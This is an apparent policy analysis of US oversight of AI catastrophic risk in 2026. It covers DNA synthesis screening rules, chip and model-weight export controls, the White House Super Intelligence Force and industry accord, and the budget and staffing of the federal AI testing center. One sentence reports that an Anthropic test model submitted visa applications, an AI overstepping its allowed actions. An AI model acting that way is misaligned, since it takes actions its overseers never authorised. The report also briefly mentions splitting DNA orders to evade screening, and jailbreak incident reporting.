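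Nine days after that date, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave the science office 90 days, until August 3, 2025, to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days after the order, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, said in a letter that he still couldn't tell whether a new framework existed (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). On its web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the preparedness office (ASPR) told visitors to wait for an update.

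The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of a genetic sequence, with software that NIST has checked. They must keep records for at least eight years, and screeners must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI.

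The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New machines must not run any job that an approved screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. ARI had asked for this kind of testing in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) because the old framework let suppliers vouch for themselves.

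A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the university, which gives it a strong reason to check what its scientists buy. The full requirements take effect in October 2027.

### Orders the policy doesn't cover

A company or hobbyist spending private money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI notes that suppliers serving both private and federally funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A novice using a chatbot could look for one of these suppliers.

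According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes the policy but points out that an attacker could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit and buy them from different suppliers. This would take more skill than ordering a whole gene, but a capable model might supply some of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many synthesizers already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it.

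Gronvall also objects that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), however, argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening requirements to keep their access to the American market. This incentive could work for large suppliers with many American customers, but it gives small suppliers without American customers no reason to change.

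AI could also weaken DNA screening. NIST has warned that current tools could miss dangerous sequences designed by AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIST houses both CAISI and the program that will test DNA screeners, so the two teams could easily compare findings, but no public rule requires them to. NIST's new duties depend on available funding, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that the money will arrive in time.

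Congress could extend screening to every buyer. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill would also order a review of gaps in federal biosecurity powers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar one in the House early in the next session.

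The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for mandatory screening of DNA orders, as have members of the DNA synthesis industry. This is easy for AI companies to support because the DNA suppliers would do most of the work. Anthropic has also proposed that frontier developers test their models for biological risks and answer to a government agency. Even if that proposal did not become law, screening every DNA order would be worthwhile because it could stop an attacker whichever model they used. Screening would not help if the attacker altered a pathogen they already had, which is one reason Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

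## Export controls on chips and model weights

US export controls bind every company that ships a controlled item abroad, whereas the federal government can impose DNA screening only on buyers with federal funding. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export advanced AI chips, and violators can go to prison. The department can issue export rules quickly because the act exempts them from the usual requirement to publish a draft and take comments. Its chip controls date from October 2022. It also wrote a control on model weights but never enforced it.

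### A license application, step by step

To sell its H200 chips to an internet company in China, for example, Nvidia first classifies the product. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of Commerce's control list, and servers containing them fall under 4A090. Nvidia then applies for a license from Commerce's export control bureau, BIS.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) requires extra paperwork for applications to export H200 chips. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and that China and Macau will get at most half as many of the chips as US customers have received. The seller must also describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and secure the building, and list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

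Other departments then review the application under Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), which sets out who can object and by when. BIS has nine days to check the classification and refer the application to State, Defense and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. The order treats a department that misses the deadline as having no objection, which favors the exporter when reviewers are overworked.

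If the departments disagree, the application climbs a ladder:

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair alone, whom the commerce secretary appoints | 14 | 5 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority of assistant secretaries from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | 11 | 5 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority of the four departments' secretaries | 11 | 5 |
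| President | The president | No limit | – |

These stages and the first 39 days add up to 90 days, the order's limit for resolving an application or sending it to the president. The count pauses while officials check the buyer's reliability or wait for a foreign government's assurances. Commerce's appointee decides the first dispute, but the other departments can outvote Commerce after that. The order also gave a vote to an arms control agency that has since become part of State. That leaves four voters, who can tie, and the order has no rule for breaking a tie.

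The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the commerce secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy, but it does not mandate the process for escalating disputes between departments. It includes only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with President Clinton's executive order, which set up that process (U.S. Code, 2023). A president could therefore replace the process with a new order.

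If BIS approves the sale, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the country. After export, BIS can check who is using them, though its enforcement staff is small and its inspectors need the foreign government's cooperation. *The U.S. Export Control System* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) describes criminal enforcement as shared by Commerce, Homeland Security and Justice.

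### From the 2022 controls to the H200

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. Biden's national security staff wanted the largest possible lead over China in computing and prevailed over the chip industry, and Commerce wrote the rules to preserve that lead.

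In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. BIS meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). BIS also created entry 4E091, the first control on model weights, which covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

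The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule imposed country-by-country quotas on mainstream products, including chips for gaming, education and agriculture. Under Trump, Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it along with 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Commerce no longer has a standing control on weights, but it may still be able to restrict a particular model by letter, as it apparently did to Anthropic in June.

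The president made the next decisions. In April 2025 the administration required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then cleared the chip for sale that summer. In December Trump said he had agreed with Xi Jinping to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent. The H200 was roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

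In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export H200 chips to China and began judging each one on its merits. The change applies to chips with limited memory speed and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200's TPP is about 16,000.

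Commerce's leadership was keen to approve sales. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Defense, State and Energy could still object to individual licenses. License files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often they objected.

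For most of 2026, the Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips than the US government. Commerce had approved ten Chinese buyers by May, but they held back after guidance from their government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The first deliveries came in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In the quarter to October 25, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family. It then stopped shipping them without publicly explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

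### Treasury overrules Commerce

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. BIS had advised that selling computing power wasn't an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China, but the company has said there is "no evidence" of that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List, which imposes extra license requirements on named foreign companies. He confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). On November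 13 he complained on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favored the listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026).

Under its regulations, Commerce can't block a listing alone, because a majority of an interagency committee can add a company, and State and Defense both have votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the list. It's unclear why a vote didn't settle the matter.

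Commerce and Justice replied jointly that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China and said he understood both sides, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

Two days after Bessent's interview, BIS released a rule on renting chips. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury has no vote in Clinton's escalation process for licensing, but it won this dispute through the White House, and Commerce issued a rule it hadn't written.

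The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any overseas data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already abroad if the data center later starts serving such customers. It applies even when a non-Chinese customer trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

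BIS also requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

The rule may go further than the law allows. Commerce had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

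### What the controls do for catastrophic risk

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the new controls partly by the danger that a rival could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or disrupt computer networks. Chips are a good target for controls because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. A state that can't get enough of them will take longer to train a frontier model and can run fewer copies of it.

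The new limit on rented chips tightly restricts training. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A customer at the limit would need more than four years at full capacity to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's old reporting rule. But running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so 750 chips could still support a serious hacking campaign. A company could also try renting just under the limit from several unconnected data centers.

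It is hard to establish whether the controls have slowed China. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, which is consistent with a chip shortage but doesn't prove that the controls caused the gap. If the controls did contribute, they gave American defenders extra months to fix flaws before a comparable model became available to anyone, though they didn't prevent the capability from spreading.

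Export law covers few of the other ways a dangerous model could reach an attacker. An American company can train such a model in the United States without an export license and sell access to Americans. The November rule covers overseas data centers, so on its face it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

Openly published weights are also outside the controls. BIS excluded them even from its January 2025 rule, and export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain. Chinese models such as Kimi K3 aren't exported from the United States.

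Distillation, or training a model on a rival model's answers, is harder to control because neither chips nor weights cross a border. In April the White House described Chinese laboratories sending millions of queries to American models for this purpose, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Commerce's June restriction on Anthropic treated access to a model as an export, and the same reasoning could cover distillation. However, the developer would still have to identify which customers are distilling its model, and blocking all foreigners would be a very drastic way to stop them.

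### Who protects the weights?

A license requirement stops companies that want to obey the law from exporting weights without permission, but if someone steals weights from a server, it only gives prosecutors another charge. The developer is therefore responsible for protecting its own weights, and no general federal rule sets a minimum standard for doing so.

Several agencies can help, including the FBI and the four in the NSPM-11 security partnerships, but the White House memorandum gives none of them overall responsibility.

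The Diffusion Rule would have gone somewhat further. Data centers that wanted preapproval to receive chips would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 15, 2026. BIS abolished that program along with the rest of the rule. Commerce requires a description of a Chinese company's physical security before the company can receive H200s, but an American developer has no similar duty for model weights that could be far more valuable to a spy.

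### Promoting exports and restricting them

Critics say Commerce can't be trusted to restrict sales because its broader job is to help American companies sell. The events of 2026 partly support them. Kessler reportedly hurried his staff, and Lutnick reportedly resisted tighter limits on Nvidia. Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed Commerce's "mismanagement" for loopholes that may have let advanced chips reach companies with ties to China's military. The rule on renting chips appeared only after another department wrote it.

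Commerce's defenders can reply that BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 controls, when the president wanted them. BIS is also separate from Commerce's export promotion office. Kessler argued in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and Nvidia says the world's AI should run on American technology. On that view, promoting exports is itself a security policy, and a department focused only on threats would ignore the harm each restriction does. SIA's complaint about gaming chips is a fair example of such harm.

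The reply is right about the main decisions. Trump himself opened the Chinese market to the H200, and he would have done so whichever department issued the licenses. His explanation for the Megaspeed delay was diplomacy, and diplomacy could have held back State just as easily. The 25 percent cut gives the whole government, not only Commerce, a financial interest in sales. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal seem closer to the problem when they ask whether "political considerations" are improperly influencing export decisions, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’*.

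Still, Commerce's control over timing matters. Clinton's order gives Defense 30 days to object to a license, but Commerce has no comparable deadline for writing a new rule when other departments ask it to close a loophole. A deadline for answering such requests, with a right of appeal to the president, would fix this without moving BIS out of Commerce. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a more ambitious reform that included a single licensing agency, but Congress never created one. Such an agency would still answer to the president. Some senators want Congress to review licenses for advanced chip sales to China, which would also limit the president's control.

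## White House coordination and the Super Intelligence Force

Treasury won its dispute with Commerce over rented chips because White House staff supported Treasury. When neither department will concede, the White House has to settle the dispute, because only the president can give orders to both. Several of his offices try to resolve such disputes before they reach him. In October 2026 Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a temporary group under the Director of National Intelligence.

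### How a dispute reaches the president

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president and coordinate the security departments. Questions go first to a committee of specialists from each department. If they can't agree, the question goes to the deputy secretaries, then the secretaries and finally the president. The council's staff have a lot of influence because they draft the papers and help choose what to discuss, but a committee can't overrule a secretary. Unlike export licensing, the process generally has no deadlines for each stage, so a question that doesn't interest the president can stay in committee for months.

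The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, mostly writes policies for other agencies to carry out. Its rules on DNA orders, for example, depend on the agencies that fund research, because those agencies can withhold grants.

Sean Cairncross is the National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021. By law, he reviews agencies' cybersecurity budgets and advises on whether they fit the national strategy, but he can't change those budgets or run an agency's operations. Even so, CAISI almost stopped publishing after he and others reportedly told it to, so an agency may obey a White House official who has no formal command over it.

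The Office of Management and Budget has the most power in routine business. It decides how much money the president requests for each department, and agencies usually need its approval before they publish a major regulation. It also oversees how agencies use AI themselves. In 2024 it convened a council of their chief AI officers, which the 2025 action plan called the main venue for coordinating AI adoption. The council's status was unclear when the plan came out, according to MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator*. Because the council's purpose is to spread the use of AI, it is poorly suited to deciding who should test a dangerous model.

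An adviser with direct access to the president may matter more than any of these offices. David Sacks, the former AI czar, could not command any department, yet Trump reportedly delayed signing Order 14409 after hearing his concerns. This settles disputes quickly, but the departments that disagree may not hear the adviser's argument until after the president has decided.

### The force and its charter

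Trump promised an AI force and a new "czar" in September, while others called for safeguards. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that he said the government would use the existing criminal and civil justice system to look for "BAD". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media. Its task was to coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World", and to handle contacts with consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators, AI companies and others. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the post gave no timeline or indication of the group's authority.

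The White House has not published the force's charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter names a chair and three vice chairs, and that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Interfax-Ukraine's *Білий дім створив робочу групу для вивчення ризиків та можливостей ШІ*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles as members. The force reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so Wiles will be both a member and a recipient of its findings.

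The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The table combines these accounts with the careers described in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

| Person | Background | Part in the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence; former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Chair; co-leads work on the accord |
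| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Vice chair; law enforcement and responsibility |
| Emil Michael | Defense under secretary; former Uber executive | Vice chair; incident reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management; former venture capitalist | Vice chair; critical infrastructure |
| Vance, Hegseth, Bessent, Wiles | Vice president, two cabinet secretaries, chief of staff | Members |
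| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Co-leads work on the accord; press lists don't name him as a member |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist; former AI czar | Outside adviser; leads the risk study |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state | Outside adviser |

The force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to report to Trump, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due on February 12, 2027. The White House also established the force for only 120 days, so unless Trump extends it, nobody on it will be responsible for carrying out the recommendations.

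According to Hindustan Times, the charter covers risks to finance, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as biosecurity. The report must also address civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

At its first meeting, the force commissioned a separate risk study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. MeriTalk reported that Trump's order setting up the council allowed at most 24 members and named Kratsios and Sacks as co-chairs. The study has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The last could include loss of control over AI agents, which Order 14409 leaves out.

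Officials on the force disagree about how much oversight AI needs. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing developers down. Sacks leads the risk study and Michael designs incident reporting, so the skeptics will write the first drafts of both. Kupor told Curi that the force might recommend that different agencies each regulate a part of AI. That would leave open who decides when those agencies disagree.

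### Reporting incidents

The force's four leaders warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael's committee is working on ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

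No public account of the warning includes a deadline, so a company can't know when a notification is late. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement. Those agencies can act against deception and crime, but a company that only notifies officials late may have committed neither. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that some state laws require developers to report critical incidents. A developer may therefore be legally required to report an incident to a state but not to the federal government.

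The force may recommend making notification a legal duty. Its charter reportedly proposes examining the question, although Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* describes a review that would suggest improvements under existing law. Stan reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Companies may also hesitate to confide in Michael's system, since he wrote the memo behind one of Anthropic's blacklistings.

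### The accord's four commitments

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on September 29. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. The accord had no deadlines until members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies on December 3. CNA (2026) reports the deadlines set at that meeting.

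| Commitment | Who checks it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior and keep them from hacking | The internal team and the auditor | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems | The board committee | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | The board committee | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
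| An independent committee of the board of directors | Nobody named | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor, and no public account of the December meeting mentions sending the results to the government. Listed companies also hire their own financial auditors, but federal law provides for inspections of those auditors and requires the companies to publish the auditors' opinions. The accord has no similar rules. Crowell & Moring notes that California enacted laws in October that create a way to validate AI auditors, which may help.

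According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that audits and reports to the board have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight. But securities law mainly punishes misleading statements, so a company that truthfully described weak controls would face little risk of punishment under it.

The timetable is also tight. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by January 31, the day the minimum standards are due, so they may have little to review except whether the company has formed a team and hired an auditor. The force's 120 days end less than two weeks later. Clayton and Cairncross lead the only government group known to be working on the accord, and it isn't clear whether that group will continue.

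The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies' lawyers may therefore be nervous about any standard that would delay a model's release, even one that would make the model safer.

### CAISSI's informal line to the White House

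Commerce's testing center, CAISSI, may now also report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to do so, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The office isn't publicly known.

Critics worry that the White House could politicize decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others hope that being closer to the president will give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the center.

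Other departments are more likely to respond to an office that has the president's attention than to a small center inside NIST. But Congress would still have to provide the money, and an informal arrangement leaves little record. If White House officials asked the testers to soften a finding, Congress might never learn of it, especially while the center isn't publishing its results.

The center's independence still matters because it probably does much of the testing. Although Order 14409 gave other agencies the lead, Curi's sources said in October that Commerce managed the voluntary reviews, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Putting the reporting line in writing and sending copies of the results to the congressional committees would keep most of the benefits of White House attention and make interference easier to detect.

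### Missing departments and borrowed powers

Press lists of the force's members include nobody from Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Health, Justice or State, though the lists may be incomplete. Commerce is the most surprising omission because it has both the testing center and the export control bureau. The force will study biosecurity without a named member from Health, and the power supply without one from Energy. Kupor leads the work on critical infrastructure, although his agency manages federal personnel. He plans to begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views.

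A small group can decide faster, and the Super Intelligence Force can invite anyone it needs. For instance, it is expected to coordinate with the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security. But a department that attends only by invitation may see a recommendation too late to change it.

The force has no publicly known budget or legal powers of its own, so its members have to rely on the powers of their other jobs. For example, the FTC can investigate a company for deceiving customers, and the Defense Department can refuse to buy from it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew whether the new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing models. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

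Trump can make executive departments cooperate without Congress. The Super Intelligence Force could coordinate them well if he backs its decisions when a cabinet secretary objects.

### An intelligence chief in charge of domestic policy

Clayton now leads broad domestic discussions on technology and the economy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His legal authority is much narrower. NSPM-11, for example, gives him a role in setting policy for the intelligence agencies' own systems. As Director of National Intelligence, he can't order Commerce to restrict a model or a company to withdraw one.

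He has some advantages, however. He sees classified reports on foreign AI that most domestic officials don't, and he is used to coordinating agencies in departments run by other people. He also knows business regulation from running the SEC. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that he expects oversight of AI to develop through discussion, as when financial companies worked out risk models with the Federal Reserve and the SEC. But those regulators could inspect and punish the companies if the discussions failed. The force can't, so the comparison supports having a regulator more than it supports having a task force.

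Clayton's two jobs can also conflict. An intelligence director is supposed to give the president unwelcome facts without defending a policy, but Clayton now leads a policy too. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". If his analysts found that China was much further behind than officials feared, that would weaken his case for speed. There is no public evidence that he has influenced such an assessment, but Congress would find it easier to trust the assessments if someone else led the policy.

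Incident reports also raise a privacy problem. A report on a jailbreak may include customers' conversations, and an intelligence chief chairs the group designing the reporting system, with a defense official in charge of the details. Michael's committee could reduce the problem by having companies remove personal data and send their reports to a civilian agency such as CISA.

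## Staff and money

CISA would need people to read those reports, but in April 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk. Commerce's testing center, CAISI, is far smaller than CISA. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of Britain's AI Security Institute, the Associated Press reports.

### Checking the $10 million

Congress set that figure in a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law. The statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST at least $55 million for AI and allows "up to" $10 million for the center. U.S. House members (2026) cited the same amounts in a letter asking House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the center's existing budget slightly higher, at $11 million. The center received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according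 to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget has barely changed, although the number of developers it has agreements with rose from two to five.

The administration asked Congress for another $16 million for 2027, which would bring the total to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment of about $1 million for all of NIST's AI work.

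The center doesn't have this money yet. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, but a stopgap law keeps the government at roughly 2026 spending levels until December 11. By late November the Senate hadn't passed any of the twelve regular spending bills (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expects another stopgap lasting until February or March. Even if Congress then approved the increase, the center would have only about half a year to spend it.

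The British institute's budget is less certain. If the center's budget is one-eighth of it, the British budget is about $80 million. In July Transformer reported that the British institute had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies a budget of just under $60 million. If the center got its $27 million, it would still have less than half the British budget by either estimate.

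NIST's figure of 93 AI posts covers all its AI work, not only the center. The $16 million increase would pay for 25 full-time workers in its first year, or about $640,000 per worker, including contracts and equipment. At that rate, $11 million would support roughly 17 people at the center, though it may have more if other agencies pay for some of them.

The other civilian bodies are much larger, but they spend most of their money on other things. A Senate draft for 2027 would give BIS, the export control bureau, $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The draft would give $590 million to the part of Commerce that promotes exports. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House* reports that the whole Energy Department would get $54.2 billion. There is no public figure for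 what Energy spends on testing commercial models. In March it offered $293 million for Genesis Mission projects, but that money is for using AI in fields such as manufacturing and nuclear energy, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

The president's budget would cut CISA's funding by about $707 million, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). The White House justified the cut by accusing CISA of putting censorship ahead of protecting critical systems. Two months after the proposal, Trump gave CISA new work in Order 14409.

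| Body | Measure | Figure | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce center | Limit set by Congress | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Federal Budget IQ |
| Commerce center | Existing budget | $11 million | Fiscal 2026 | NIST |
| Commerce center | Requested budget | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | NIST |
| Commerce center | Staff | About 17 (estimate) | 2026 | Calculated from NIST |
| UK AI Security Institute | Budget | About $80 million (implied) | 2026 | Associated Press |
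| UK AI Security Institute | Budget | Just under $60 million (implied) | 2026 | Transformer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Staff | More than three times the center's | 2026 | Transformer |
| BIS | Budget in Senate draft | $414.2 million | Fiscal 2027 | Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans |
| CISA | Proposed cut | About $707 million | Fiscal 2027 | Government Executive |
| CISA | Fall in staff since January 2025 | Nearly 1,000 | April 2026 | MeriTalk |
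| Energy | Whole department, in Senate draft | $54.2 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Defense Daily |
| Energy | Offer for Genesis projects | $293 million | March 2026 | Liu |
| Energy | Scientists, engineers and researchers at its laboratories | More than 40,000 | 2024 | Senate bill of that year |

### How the center lost people

The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Many federal employees accepted an offer that year to resign early and keep their pay until September. NIST's main research account fell from 2,675 posts in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, while its AI work grew from 81 posts to 93. But in 2025 NIST had the equivalent of only 67 full-time workers in those 81 AI posts, which suggests that about one in six was vacant.

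Collin Burns was director for only days in April 2026. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department said instead that it had selected someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

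It was reasonable to object that Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer. But Commerce could have kept him out of decisions about the company. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for a company the center tests, and his removal gives other researchers from Anthropic a good reason not to apply.

The replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, which Commerce confirmed to Axios on July 20. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since then. He also runs the rest of NIST, which has about 2,700 posts, so he can't give the center his full attention.

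In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, CNA reports. Under the October plan, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Their departure would be a large loss for an office of about 17 people. Kratsios's office couldn't easily pay for replacements, because its budget is only $8 million, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

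The center still had some excellent people in July. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety, and Transformer described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

### How it could add people

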